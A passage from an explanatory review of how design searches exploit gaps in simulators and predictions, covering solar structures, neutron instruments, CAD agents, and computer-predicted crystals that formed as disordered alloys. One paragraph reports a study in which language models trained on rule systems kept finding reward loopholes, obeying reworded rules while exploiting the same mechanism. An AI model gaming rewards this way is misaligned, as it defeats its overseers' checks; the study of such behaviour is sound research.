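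The team behind the original simulator had a partial safeguard of this sort. In *Solar Energy Generation in Three Dimensions*, Bernardi, Ferralis and colleagues (2011) computed shade at 100 points per panel during their searches to save time, then rechecked the best designs at 10,000 points. This exposes errors from coarse sampling, but it might not expose a rounding error, since all 10,000 rays could pass through the same narrow gap.

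### The corrected designs

After the corrections, Brenner and colleagues searched under three limits on panel area.

| Design | Panel area allowed (multiples of the base) | Energy on 21 June (mWh) | Share of the open cube's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 44.7% |
| Tilted sawtooth | 3 | 1,837.8 | 81.1% |
| High table | 3 | 2,011.8 | 88.8% |
| Open cube, designed by people | 5 | 2,265.3 | 100% |
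| South-facing cavity with a central wall | 5 | 2,330.5 | 102.9% |
| Tilted waffle | 20 | 2,314.1 | 102.2% |

The energies are small because they match a tabletop model about 35 millimetres wide, although the paper describes a box 20 metres wide. The important figures are the ratios between designs.

The high table, whose two walls face east and west, collects 88.8 percent of the cube's energy with 40 percent less panel area. Three flat panels side by side would use the same panel area as the table and collect 3,037 mWh, about 50 percent more than the table. Arranging panels in three dimensions is worthwhile only where roof space is scarcer than panels.

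The cavity's 2.9 percent lead over the cube could not have been much larger. An open cube already blocks every direct ray that crosses its box, because light entering through the top strikes a wall or the floor. The cube's yield is about 87 percent of the energy ceiling calculated above, and reflection accounts for most of the rest. The cavity's advantage must therefore come from losing less light to reflection, so it depends on how shiny the cells are and how well the program follows reflected rays. One of the errors Antigravity found was in that part of the code.

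The waffle did slightly worse than the cavity despite being allowed four times the panel area. Brenner and colleagues suggest that crowded panels shade each other so much that the yield levels off. But the cavity also satisfies the looser area limit, so the search missed a better design that was open to it. The corrections had removed designs that won by exploiting the simulator, but they did not guarantee that the search would find the best design.

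### A clear day in June

The corrected simulator still covers only one clear day. It treats all light as coming straight from the sun and makes the sun 10 percent brighter to stand in for light scattered by the sky. The waffle's east-west partitions tilt 19° to the south, which is the sun's angle from vertical at noon on that day. The noon angle is 42° at the equinox and 66° at the winter solstice, so the waffle is fitted to the one condition it was scored on, much like an airfoil optimized for a single speed.

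Bernardi and colleagues had earlier simulated a full year in Boston and obtained 166 kWh per square metre of base for a flat panel, 464 for the open cube and 478 for a funnel-shaped structure with features from a previous evolutionary search. The funnel's lead over the cube is 2.9 percent, the same as the cavity's lead on one day. Comparing the cavity over a year with the funnel, a tougher baseline than the cube, would show more clearly what the new search added.

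Bernardi and colleagues also built the open cube and measured it on a sunny June day. It produced 2.25 Wh, almost exactly the simulated 2.27 Wh, but they attribute the close match to errors that cancelled out. The flat panel beside it produced 1.22 Wh, well above the simulated 1.01 Wh, probably because it collected scattered light in the morning and evening. The cube therefore produced 1.84 times as much energy as the panel, compared with 2.25 times in the simulation.

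They write that differences of 5 to 15 percent between simulation and experiment are not uncommon, and the cavity's lead is only 2.9 percent. The lead may still be real, because some of the error would affect the cube and the cavity alike and cancel in a comparison. Confirming it would require measuring the two side by side.

Not every omission favors the three-dimensional designs. In outdoor tests, their advantage over a flat panel grew under cloud, and on a clear November day the cube collected 4.88 times as much energy as the flat panel.

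Panels in a folded solar structure receive unequal light, which causes electrical losses when they are wired together. Brenner and colleagues leave out these losses. When Bernardi and colleagues connected four cells and covered some with black tape, the output fell because the covered cells drained power from the others. Putting a diode on each cell removed most of the loss but added parts and a small voltage drop.

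The simulator also leaves out wind, which would push hard on tall, thin walls. When Bernardi and colleagues chose a shape for a solar charging tower for electric bicycles, their best design had a simulated yield of 3,017 kWh a year. They picked one with 2,525 kWh, 16 percent less, because of weather and wind, which the score did not include.

### Optimizing through a learned simulator

A learned simulator adds another source of error, because its predictions are most reliable near its training examples and an optimizer can move far from them. Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022) warned in *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* that optimizers can exploit regions where these predictions are unreliable. Their team at DeepMind searched with the learned model but judged the finished designs with the conventional simulator that had supplied the training data.

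One of their tasks was to reshape an airfoil to reduce its drag without changing its lift. They trained five neural networks, each on a separate part of a set of 10,000 randomly deformed airfoils. At each step, the optimizer averaged the changes calculated from the five networks.

Averaging helps when the networks make different errors. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging five networks reduces the error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and a shape that exploits an error in one network will probably not exploit the same error in the other four. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five share.

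The airfoil optimized with a single network had a drag coefficient of 0.01919 in the conventional simulator, compared with 0.01898 for the one optimized with an ensemble of five and 0.01902 for the one from a specialized solver. The single network's result was already within 1 percent of the specialized solver's, so there was little exploitation left for the ensemble to prevent. The team also limited the designs to rule out obvious exploits. They set bounds on the airfoil so that it could not become infinitely thin, and in a task about steering water with a sculpted landscape, they restricted the landscape's height so that it could not reach the floor and solve the task trivially.

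The conventional simulator also had faults, such as letting water particles get stuck between the segments of jointed tools in some tasks. The learned model's training data contained no examples of this, and the model predicted more plausible motion. Allen and colleagues suggest that designs made with the learned model might therefore transfer better to the real world in such cases. Because of these faults, rescoring with the conventional simulator can mark down a good design or approve a bad one.

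### Design agents with a structural check

Language models can also draw parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software and revise them after a structural analysis. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) divided this work among four agents, which plan a part, write its code, inspect its geometry and assess its strength. The agents had to design a part that fit a given space and carried given loads with a safety factor between 2 and 5, using as little material as possible. The safety factor is the stress at which the metal yields divided by the highest computed stress.

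When the design loop included finite element analysis, 49 of 83 designs (59 percent) had a safety factor in the target range. When the agents could judge only how the part looked, 6 of 27 (22 percent) did. Most of the designs that missed the range without the analysis were too strong, which wastes material but is safe.

The agents could read the results of the analysis but not change them. Their designs failed mostly because parts extended beyond the allowed space or did not connect. The failure rate depended heavily on the model. Designs by Gemini 3 Flash extended beyond the allowed space in 8.7 percent of cases, and those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 85.7 percent. More rounds of revision tended to make the results less stable. Berger and colleagues suggest that future systems should detect when a design has become unrecoverable.

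Loose parts appear in both this study and the solar one, but only the solar evaluator rewarded them. Its ray tracer counted the light that a floating panel collects. In a bracket, nothing holds a loose piece in place, so the structural equations have no unique solution and the analysis fails. Disconnected parts are therefore mistakes by the CAD agents, not exploits. Missing physics in a simulator is dangerous mainly when it improves a design's score.

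The agents' search was also mild, with at most ten rounds per part and a target range to reach rather than a score to maximize. The designs' average safety factors were between 4.0 and 5.0, close to the upper limit, so few designs relied on the analysis being accurate to within a few percent. But the same analysis was used to guide and evaluate the designs, and it left out vibration, heat and ease of manufacture. A harder search for the lightest part might exploit those omissions.

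### Leaks that came back

Ding and Do (2026), in *NeutronGym*, tested their evaluator more aggressively. They built tasks in which AI models design instruments that direct beams of neutrons onto a sample, and a program scores each design by tracing individual neutrons. Before trusting the scores, Ding and Do tried to get them without designing anything, and they found nine flaws in the scoring or the tasks.

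One instrument sends neutrons through two pinholes onto a sample. A small block called a beamstop catches the neutrons that pass straight through, so the detector counts only those the sample has scattered. A search adjusted the pinhole sizes to increase this count. Without constraints, it widened the pinholes until the direct beam spilled past the beamstop and the detector counted the spill as signal. An upper limit on the width of the pattern on the detector did not prevent this, because the leaked beam made the pattern narrower, so Ding and Do added a lower limit as well.

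The leak turned up again in a larger set of automatically generated tasks. Opening both pinholes as far as possible, with no search or AI model, solved 8 of 25 tasks, and in one case the count was 11,992 times the target. Of 35 stored designs meant to represent the best achievable performance, 22 relied on the leak. Ding and Do then addressed the cause of the leak, which the earlier width limits had not done, by checking the geometry directly and rejecting any pinholes that let the straight beam past the beamstop.

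For two groups of tasks, they also calculated a ceiling on the beam's intensity, similar to the energy ceiling for the solar box. The ceiling follows from a conservation law under which mirrors and pinholes cannot pack neutrons more densely in position and direction than the source does. Their check rejects any score more than 10 percent above the ceiling. It needs no reference design and applies to shapes that nobody has thought of. But it is too loose to catch the leak, because the leaked neutrons did pass through the pinholes and the error was counting them as scattered.

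Corrections can also reject good designs. The ceiling initially flagged a legitimate instrument at 1.14 times the limit because the simulation had recorded only 250 neutrons. With ten times as many simulated rays, the result fell to 0.99 times the limit. Ding and Do now apply the ceiling only when the simulation has recorded enough neutrons.

Corrections were less effective in a study outside engineering. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models to score well in simulated systems of written rules. Whenever a model found a loophole, the program added a rule to close it, and training continued. In five of these systems, they extended the process to 100 rounds. The best scores levelled off early, but the models kept finding new loopholes. Many of the added rules addressed the wording of a strategy but not its underlying mechanism,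 so the models learned to comply with the new wording while exploiting the same mechanism.

This result may not carry over to engineering, because written rules are easier to reinterpret than the position of a beamstop and because another language model simulated the world. Liu and colleagues call their environments a controlled proxy. The levelling of the scores is mildly encouraging for designers, since an endless supply of loopholes does less harm if each new one gains little.

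### When correction settles

People usually stop correcting a simulator when they stop finding exploits, which depends on how noticeable the exploits are. Panels floating in mid-air are obvious in a picture. Slivers less than a millimetre across are easy to miss, but a score well above the energy ceiling would have revealed them. An exploit that raised the score by only 3 percent would have looked like a modest success. Large errors in the solar search are therefore more likely to be caught than errors about the size of the cavity's lead.

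A few searches that find no gaps are weak evidence that none remain. Suppose each new search has a 30 percent chance of finding a remaining gap. Even if the reviewers recognized every exploit, three searches (the number of area limits in the solar study) would all find nothing 34 percent of the time (0.7³). Ten searches would all find nothing about 3 percent of the time.

Who does the checking also matters. In the solar study, Antigravity and a human expert looked for violations together, and Antigravity then wrote the corrections, so anything neither of them thought to question would have survived every round. Ding and Do attacked their own scores without waiting for a suspicious design to turn up. They also checked how varied the successful designs were. In one family of tasks, the 141 successes came from only 42 different designs, one of which was used 17 times. This led them to discover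 that a quarter of the tasks could be solved by almost any instrument that let the beam through, which their automatic test of single fixed answers had missed.

The size of the design space affects how many gaps a search can reach. Ding and Do's generated tasks have only two or three adjustable numbers, few enough to test a grid of combinations, and the leak still occurred at the edge of the allowed range. Each triangular solar panel has nine coordinates, so the 20 triangles of the high table have 180, and the language model could also change the number of panels. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD* (2026) describes agents that work with more than a thousand parameters on stents, the mesh tubes that hold arteries open. In earlier studies of this kind that report design size, the language models write designs of between 2 and 25 values.

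Nobody can test a grid over a thousand parameters, but it is possible to restrict the search instead. In *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (2026), the program adjusts each proposal to satisfy a fixed set of feasibility rules before scoring it, so it never scores a design that breaks them. This works only for rules that someone has written down. A rule based on the cause of an error, such as the path of a beam or the energy entering a box, can exclude many exploits at once, including some the search has not yet found.

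## Attempts to make materials that computers predicted

Engineers can recheck a bracket or a solar panel with a better simulator, but chemists usually test a predicted crystal more directly, by mixing the elements, heating them and identifying what forms. The standard instrument for this is an X-ray diffractometer. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives each crystal its own pattern of peaks. Chemists compare the measured pattern with those computed for candidate structures. In four trials published between 2023 and 2026, many of the predicted structures did not form because atoms of different elements had mixed within the crystals.

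### Atoms that share sites

Substitutional disorder means that different elements randomly share the same kind of site in a crystal. In an oxide of magnesium and nickel, for example, the metal atoms sit at the corners and face centres of stacked cubes, with oxygen atoms in the spaces between them. Neighbouring cubes share corners and faces, so each cube has four metal atoms of its own, one from the corners and three from the faces. If nickel occupies every corner and magnesium every face centre, the crystal is ordered and has the formula Mg₃NiO₄. In the disordered version, every metal site has a one-quarter chance of holding nickel. The formula stays the same and the atoms sit in almost the same places.

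DFT cannot handle a quarter of a nickel atom, so the large databases of computed crystals contain only ordered arrangements. The usual calculation at absolute zero also leaves out the advantage that disorder gains as the temperature rises, because random arrangements far outnumber ordered ones. The mixing entropy for each shared site is

ΔS = −k Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

where k is Boltzmann's constant and xᵢ is the share of the sites that element i occupies. With shares of 3/4 and 1/4, ΔS is 0.56k. At 1,000 °C this lowers the free energy of the disordered crystal by 0.062 eV per metal atom, or 0.031 eV per atom if the oxygen counts too. Order survives at that temperature only if it lowers the energy by more than about 0.03 eV per atom compared with random mixing.

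X-rays can often distinguish the two versions. In ordered Mg₃NiO₄, layers whose metal atoms are half nickel alternate with layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium. These layers reflect X-rays differently, which produces an extra peak at about 21 degrees. In the disordered crystal, all the layers have the same average composition, so their reflections cancel at that angle and the peak disappears.

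### The A-Lab

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. The researchers chose 58 targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, all on the convex hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes per target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and X-rayed it, and software interpreted the pattern. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm used the results to suggest a better recipe. Szymanski and colleagues reported that the laboratory made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71 percent.

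Chemists at Princeton and University College London disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluding that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They focused on 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the product. In 24 of these, they found no evidence of the predicted atomic order and identified a known disordered version of the compound. In three others, the A-Lab had identified the compound correctly, but it was already known. They also judged half of the 36 fits between computed and measured diffraction patterns too poor to establish the sample's structure or purity.

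Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the 24. The A-Lab's sample lacked the peak that would indicate order, and the size of the cube matched a random mixture. The cube's edge measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and in mixtures it changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The sample measured 4.203, which corresponds to 26 percent nickel. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years. Five more of the targets were ordered versions of lead-antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s.

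Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they do not call their own fits definitive. They also accept that another recipe might produce ordered Mg₃NiO₄.

In their January 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After refitting the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They dropped one further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been mistakenly included in the training data. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it forms "either an ordered or partially disordered version" of the target.

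The number 36 appears on both sides of the dispute, but it refers to different sets of samples.

| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Original paper | Targets the robots made, seven of them as less than half of the sample |
| 36 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues | Targets that made up more than half of the sample, including two that people finished by hand |
| 24 of those 36 | Leeman and colleagues | Samples with no evidence of the predicted order and a known disordered version |
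| 0 | Leeman and colleagues | New materials |
| 36 of 57 | Corrected paper | Targets the robots made, ordered or partly disordered, with no claim of novelty |

Both sides can be right about a sample such as Mg₃NiO₄, because a disordered product meets the A-Lab's definition of success and is also a long-known mixture. They disagree more substantially about the quality of the fits. Szymanski and colleagues say that in each of their 36 successes, a satisfactory fit requires including the target. This supports the claim that the robots made something with the right composition and basic structure, but it doesn't confirm that they made the ordered crystals that DFT had predicted to be stable.

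Besides omitting disorder, the calculations were sometimes inaccurate. Szymanski and colleagues attribute three of the A-Lab's 17 failures to such errors. For example, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists make LaMnO₃ routinely, but DFT places it 0.12 eV per atom above the hull. Because DFT underestimates the stability of this competing compound, it predicted that La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would be stable.

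### A designed oxide

The A-Lab's targets had to be stable but did not need any particular property. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) asked the MatterGen model for crystals with a chosen bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression from all sides. The model generated 8,192 candidates for each of four values up to 200 GPa (steel's is about 160 GPa). Filters for novelty, stability and other criteria left 75 candidates. Experts picked four of these to make, and one synthesis succeeded.

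The product was a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆, which Zeni and colleagues described as a disordered version of the ordered crystal MatterGen had proposed. The design target was 200 GPa, and DFT predicted 222 GPa for the ordered crystal. They measured 169 GPa, according to Juelsholt (2026) in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*. That is 16 percent below the target and 24 percent below the DFT value.

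Disorder probably doesn't explain this shortfall. Zeni and colleagues also computed the stiffness of two other ordered arrangements that approximate the same disordered crystal, and both came out at about 219 GPa, so moving the metal atoms around hardly changed the prediction. The cause may be the sample's composition, the measurement or DFT itself.

Juelsholt reanalysed the published X-ray data and identified the product as a member of a known series of oxides. In these oxides, tantalum and chromium share the metal sites, and the proportions can vary continuously from pure chromium oxide to about 65 percent tantalum. Chemists reported the member with equal parts tantalum and chromium in 1971. The designers had it in the reference data they used to check for novelty, but the check did not match it to the ordered candidate.

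The two analyses also disagree about what the sample contains. Zeni and colleagues found one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, as predicted, and 2 percent leftover chromium oxide by weight. Juelsholt found 43 percent tantalum and 57 percent chromium on the metal sites, with 10 percent leftover chromium oxide. Zeni and colleagues' fit assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt's fit needed a correction for an instrument whose details were unknown, so its estimate of the composition is also uncertain.

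A mass balance offers a rough check, assuming the starting powders contained two chromium atoms per tantalum atom and nothing escaped. If leftover chromium oxide makes up 10 percent of the product by weight, tantalum must occupy about 40 percent of the remaining crystal's metal sites. If it makes up 2 percent, tantalum must occupy about 34 percent. Each analysis is therefore roughly internally consistent, and the question is mainly how much chromium failed to react.

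The oxide is new in the sense that nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed, but it lies within a series that chemists had already mapped. Juelsholt argues that a new composition in such a series matters only if it improves a property, and cites a bulk modulus of 181 GPa for the half-and-half compound, known since 1971. If the two measurements are comparable, the designed material is less stiff than that compound.

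Juelsholt also faults MatterGen for not proposing the stiffer known compound, but this criticism is weaker because the designers had filtered out known materials. Juelsholt could not identify any other published MatterGen prediction as a known compound, apart from some iron-based oxides that probably have the same problem with disorder. Juelsholt did not contact the designers before publishing.

### Superconductors that turned out to be alloys

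A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below its critical temperature. Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, trained a generative model on about two million computed crystals and then on 7,183 superconductors with computed critical temperatures. They guided it towards chosen critical temperatures and generated 200,000 structures, of which 34,027 were new and distinct. Filters for metallic behaviour, energy, stable vibrations and critical temperature left 773 candidates predicted by DFT to superconduct above 5 kelvin (K).

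The loose energy filter admitted crystals up to 0.2 eV per atom above the hull. For the synthesis trial, the team kept three-element compounds whose elements were easy to melt together in an electric arc, and removed one well-studied family of structures. Only two of the remaining 46 candidates lay on or below the hull. The team made both, along with 16 others chosen for variety.

Nine of the 18 samples superconducted above 4.2 K, the temperature of liquid helium. Prakash and colleagues then X-rayed these nine and the two that should have been stable, and none of the eleven had its predicted structure. They did not X-ray the other seven.

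| Target | Predicted critical temperature (K) | Measured (K) | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nb₂TaZr | 19.6 | 9.7 | Disordered alloy |
| HfTa₄Zr | 13.7 | 7.3 | Disordered alloy |
| Hf₂Nb₃Ru | 9.7 | 6.8 | Several phases |
| Re₄TaZr | 18.7 | 5.25 | The known compound Re₂Zr and another metal phase |
| MoNbTa₂ | 7.0 | None above 4.2 | Disordered alloy |

Most of the samples were alloys with atoms at the corners and center of repeating cubes, and the metals were distributed randomly among those positions. Others also contained known two-metal compounds. This largely explains the nine successes, because the model's candidates combined metals that often superconduct when mixed. Niobium-zirconium alloys, for example, were already known to superconduct at 8 to 11 K, so it is unsurprising that a mixture of niobium, tantalum and zirconium did so at 9.7 K.

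The measured temperatures were typically about half the predicted ones. The predictions depend on a parameter for the repulsion between electrons, and with a higher value of that parameter, three of the nine samples had higher measured temperatures than predicted. This closer agreement would not show that the calculations were right, because they describe crystals that did not form.

Being below the hull was weak evidence that these predicted crystals would form, because mixing entropy can favor a random alloy instead. In a random alloy with the composition MoNbTa₂, the mixing entropy is 1.04k per atom, which lowers the free energy by 0.11 eV per atom at 1,000 °C. The ordered crystal was only 0.012 eV per atom below the hull. The comparison is rough, because that margin is relative to other computed crystals and not to the random alloy. However, these metals solidify at much higher temperatures,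 where entropy lowers the free energy even more.

The hull also had few competing phases to compare the candidates with. About two thirds of the two-metal systems relevant to the predictions have no known ordered compound, often because the metals dissolve in each other in any proportion. Prakash and colleagues suggest that their model may be "expertly identifying gaps in existing materials data" instead of finding materials that people can make.

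Disorder can also make a prediction wrong for a compound that does form. Chemists first made LiMoN₂, a layered nitride, in the early 1990s. Calculations for a perfectly ordered crystal predicted that it would superconduct. In real samples, some of the lithium and molybdenum atoms trade places, and the material does not superconduct as predicted. Checking only whether the compound exists would not reveal this error.

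### Thirty-four compounds in an arc furnace

The same Florida group next tested the databases themselves. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together under argon, then heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week. They compared each sample's X-ray pattern with ordered and disordered models.

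| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted stable structure | 6 |
| Another ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered alloy | 1 |
| A mixture of other phases | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Eight of the 34 compounds formed in some ordered structure. A more thorough literature search then showed that chemists had already reported three of the eight. The team counts GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si as new materials by the strictest standard, which requires an ordered compound at a composition nobody had reported.

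Up to three of the ten disordered cases may be successes. In two of them, the predicted structure differs from the disordered one only in the arrangement of iron and cobalt. These elements are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally. The peaks that would reveal their order would be at most 0.04 percent as strong as the main peak, too weak for the instrument to detect.

In Hf₂MoIr, the molybdenum and iridium atoms were still arranged randomly, instead of in the predicted order, after a week of heating at 1,000 °C. The random arrangement may be the stable one at that temperature. If the predicted order becomes stable only at lower temperatures, the atoms may move too slowly there to reach it.

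Three checks largely separated the successes from the failures. The first required the probability of disorder, which a learned model estimated from the chemical formula alone, to be below 20 percent. The second required the compound to lie below the hull in the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), one of the three databases. The third required a predicted low-energy structure to be dynamically stable, meaning that small displacements of its atoms do not make it collapse into another arrangement. Eight of the eleven targets that passed all three checks formed, and none of the other 23 did.

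If the checks were unrelated to the outcome, the probability that all eight successes would fall among the eleven would be about 1 in 110,000. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the team chose the combination of checks after seeing the results for the same 34 compounds. The estimate for ZrPt₅Si rounds to 20 percent, so a slightly stricter limit would have excluded this compound, one of the three new materials. Even if the team had chosen the checks in advance, eight successes out of eleven would be compatible with a true success rate from about 43 to 90 percent. Applying the same checks to a new set of targets would be a much better test.

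Valentini, Di Gianluca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Experimentally Realizable Superconductors with Disorder-Aware Guided Diffusion*, describe all eight as having formed in the predicted structure, but two of them formed in a different ordered structure with a slightly higher computed energy. GdPt₂Ge is a borderline case because the team selected it from OQMD, but it formed in the structure that is lowest in energy in another database, Alexandria.

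Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For two titanium-platinum compounds, the values differed by about 0.1 eV per atom, so at least one value for each must be wrong. Such disagreements point to inaccurate energies or missing structures, and modeling disorder would not fix them.

Predictions at absolute zero can work well when the chemistry is suitable. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which Gautier and colleagues tried to make 16 compounds from one family with a favourable number of electrons, and 15 formed as predicted. The six that came out as pure samples lay at least 0.13 eV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight successes in Florida. Most of the 15 also had a low estimated probability of disorder. In another trial, none of the 15 sulfides and selenides formed.

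### Whether the search made disorder likelier

These failures show that the predictions omitted disorder. They are evidence of exploitation only if aiming at a property also made disorder more common.

Valentini and colleagues tested this for superconductors with the same kind of generative model that Prakash and colleagues used. They generated 5,000 structures without a target and 5,000 while steering towards a high critical temperature, then estimated the probability of disorder for each structure. Steering raised the median predicted critical temperature from 1.5 K to 8.5 K and reduced the share of structures that looked reliably ordered from 18.2 percent to 9.8 percent.

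The training data suggest why. Of the 7,183 superconductors used for the second stage of training, 23.8 percent looked reliably ordered, but only 15.2 percent of those with critical temperatures above 5 K did. Many of the metals that make good superconductors also mix easily with each other. A search for higher critical temperatures therefore moves towards combinations of elements for which the assumption of order is less reliable. This is exploitation in the sense used here, although the search gains nothing from the disorder itself.

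Steering raised the share of structures that failed the test for order only modestly, from 82 to 90 percent, so most of the disorder in the 18-compound trial would probably have occurred without it. The comparison also relies on a classifier that uses only chemical formulas. Nobody has made matched sets of steered and unsteered candidates to see which are disordered more often.

In one test, Prakash and colleagues set the model a target critical temperature of 110 K, far above anything in its training data. It mostly generated ordinary structures with low predicted temperatures, rather than exploiting the predictor more crudely by generating strange ones with falsely high predictions.

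Searching for novelty may introduce its own bias. Ten of the 34 targets in the later trial came from combinations of three elements for which nobody had reported a three-element compound. The team hoped to find undiscovered materials in these systems, but none of the ten targets formed, compared with eight of the other 24. If both groups had the same chance of success, a split this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. Some of these systems may have no reported compounds because their elements don't form ordered ones, in which case choosing unexplored systems partly selects for failure. The ten targets also tended to have high estimated probabilities of disorder, so the two explanations overlap.

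A similar bias may have affected the A-Lab. Its targets had to be nearly stable and absent from the records of known crystals. An ordered version of a known disordered compound can easily meet both conditions, because it is chemically plausible and the records list only the disordered version. The evidence for this bias is indirect, since roughly half of all recorded inorganic crystals have some disorder anyway. A single successful synthesis of MatterGen's oxide can't show whether aiming for stiffness made disorder more likely.

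### Capturing carbon dioxide from wet gas

Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals built from metal atoms and carbon-based linkers. Their pores can trap carbon dioxide from power station exhaust, which also contains nitrogen and water vapour. Many computer searches scored these materials on how well they separate carbon dioxide from nitrogen and ignored the water, which often competes with carbon dioxide for the same sites. Some later searches have included this competition.

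A standard model of competition shows how this changes the ranking. If each site holds one molecule, the share of sites that hold carbon dioxide is

θ = K_c p_c / (1 + K_c p_c + K_w p_w)

Here p_c and p_w are the pressures of carbon dioxide and water vapour, and K_c and K_w measure how strongly the sites bind each gas. Nitrogen binds weakly enough to ignore in this example. The example uses two hypothetical materials, with carbon dioxide at 0.15 bar and water vapour at 0.05 bar.

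| Material | K_c (per bar) | K_w (per bar) | Sites holding CO₂ in dry gas | Sites holding CO₂ in wet gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,000 | 86% | 11% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 75% | 67% |

A search that scores materials on how they perform in dry gas picks material A, which is nearly useless in real exhaust. If materials that bind carbon dioxide strongly also tend to bind water strongly, then selecting harder for carbon dioxide binding makes the water problem worse. Drying the gas first would solve the problem, but it costs too much.

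Peter Boyd, Berend Smit and colleagues took water into account in *Data-driven design of metal–organic frameworks for wet flue gas CO2 capture* (2019). They searched more than 300,000 computer-generated frameworks for pockets that bind carbon dioxide strongly, then looked for pockets that don't bind water well. One promising type has two parallel, flat carbon rings about 7 ångströms apart. A carbon dioxide molecule fits well between them, but there is little there for water to bond with.

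The team then made two frameworks that contain such pockets and remain stable in water. Humidity did not reduce how much carbon dioxide the frameworks captured, and they outperformed some commercial materials in wet gas. Two frameworks are too few to estimate a success rate. Boyd and colleagues write that choosing the best material still requires tests in an industrial setting and a study of the whole capture process.

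## Statistical checks of predicted materials

The Florida group tried to make 34 compounds, but GNoME alone lists hundreds of thousands, too many to make. Researchers therefore also estimate how many predictions would prove wrong if the calculations included an omitted effect. They either compare the predicted crystals with records of measured ones or compute the missing effect with a fast model. These estimates cover whole databases but depend heavily on the quality of the records or model.

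### A classifier trained on measured crystals

In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) describe the classifier that supplied the disorder probabilities in the Florida trials. They found some form of disorder in 47 percent of the roughly 220,000 measured structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). They kept only crystals measured at room temperature and normal pressure, because disorder depends on both, and removed those with positional disorder, in which atoms of one element are spread over sites that are partly empty. Of the remaining 118,684 structures, 35 percent had substitutional disorder.

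In the record, chemically similar elements, especially the rare earths, often share a site. Positive and negative ions almost never do, because swapping them would upset the balance of charge. Disorder is more common in compounds with more elements, because they are more likely to contain two that can replace each other.

The classifier represents each element in a chemical formula by a list of numbers that summarizes its chemistry, weighted by the element's share of the formula. It feeds these lists one after another into a neural network, which estimates the probability that the crystal is disordered. Jakob and colleagues trained the classifier on 60 percent of the structures, tuned it on 10 percent and tested it on the rest. The classifier labelled 90 percent of the test structures correctly. Calling every crystal ordered would have scored 65 percent, and a simple rule based on the pair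 of elements most prone to mixing scored 75 percent.

The 90 percent figure may be slightly too high. The 118,684 structures have only 79,788 different compositions, so a random split probably put some compositions in both the training and test sets.

Jakob and colleagues counted the compounds predicted to be disordered using two thresholds. The first counts a compound as disordered if the classifier gives it a probability of disorder above 50 percent. The second raises the cutoff to 70 percent, which wrongly flags just under 5 percent of the ordered crystals in the test set but misses more of the disordered ones than the 50 percent cutoff does.

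### Rates in the computed databases

Jakob and colleagues then applied the classifier to compounds known only from calculations. Among Materials Project entries with no match in the ICSD, it flagged 39 percent at the stricter threshold and 47 percent at the looser one. They also tested a later GNoME release with 554,054 structures, all within 0.001 eV per atom of the convex hull, and the classifier flagged 80 to 84 percent of them.

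GNoME's compounds tend to have more elements, which accounts for some of the difference. The project also looked for compositions missing from other computed databases. As with the A-Lab's targets, this may have favoured ordered versions of known disordered compounds.

GNoME's compositions differ greatly from those the classifier learned from, and Jakob and colleagues warn that this makes its predictions considerably less certain. A short calculation shows how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. If p is the true share of disordered compounds, s the fraction of them that the classifier catches, and f the fraction of ordered compounds that it wrongly flags, then

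flagged share = s p + f (1 − p)

Suppose the classifier flags 95 percent of disordered compounds and 80 percent of all GNoME compounds. Even if it wrongly flagged half of the ordered compounds, 67 percent of GNoME compounds would still be disordered. For that share to be only 35 percent, as in the measured crystals, the classifier would have to wrongly flag 72 percent of ordered compounds, compared with less than 5 percent in the test. The 80 percent figure is therefore unreliable, but disorder is probably much more common in GNoME than among known crystals.

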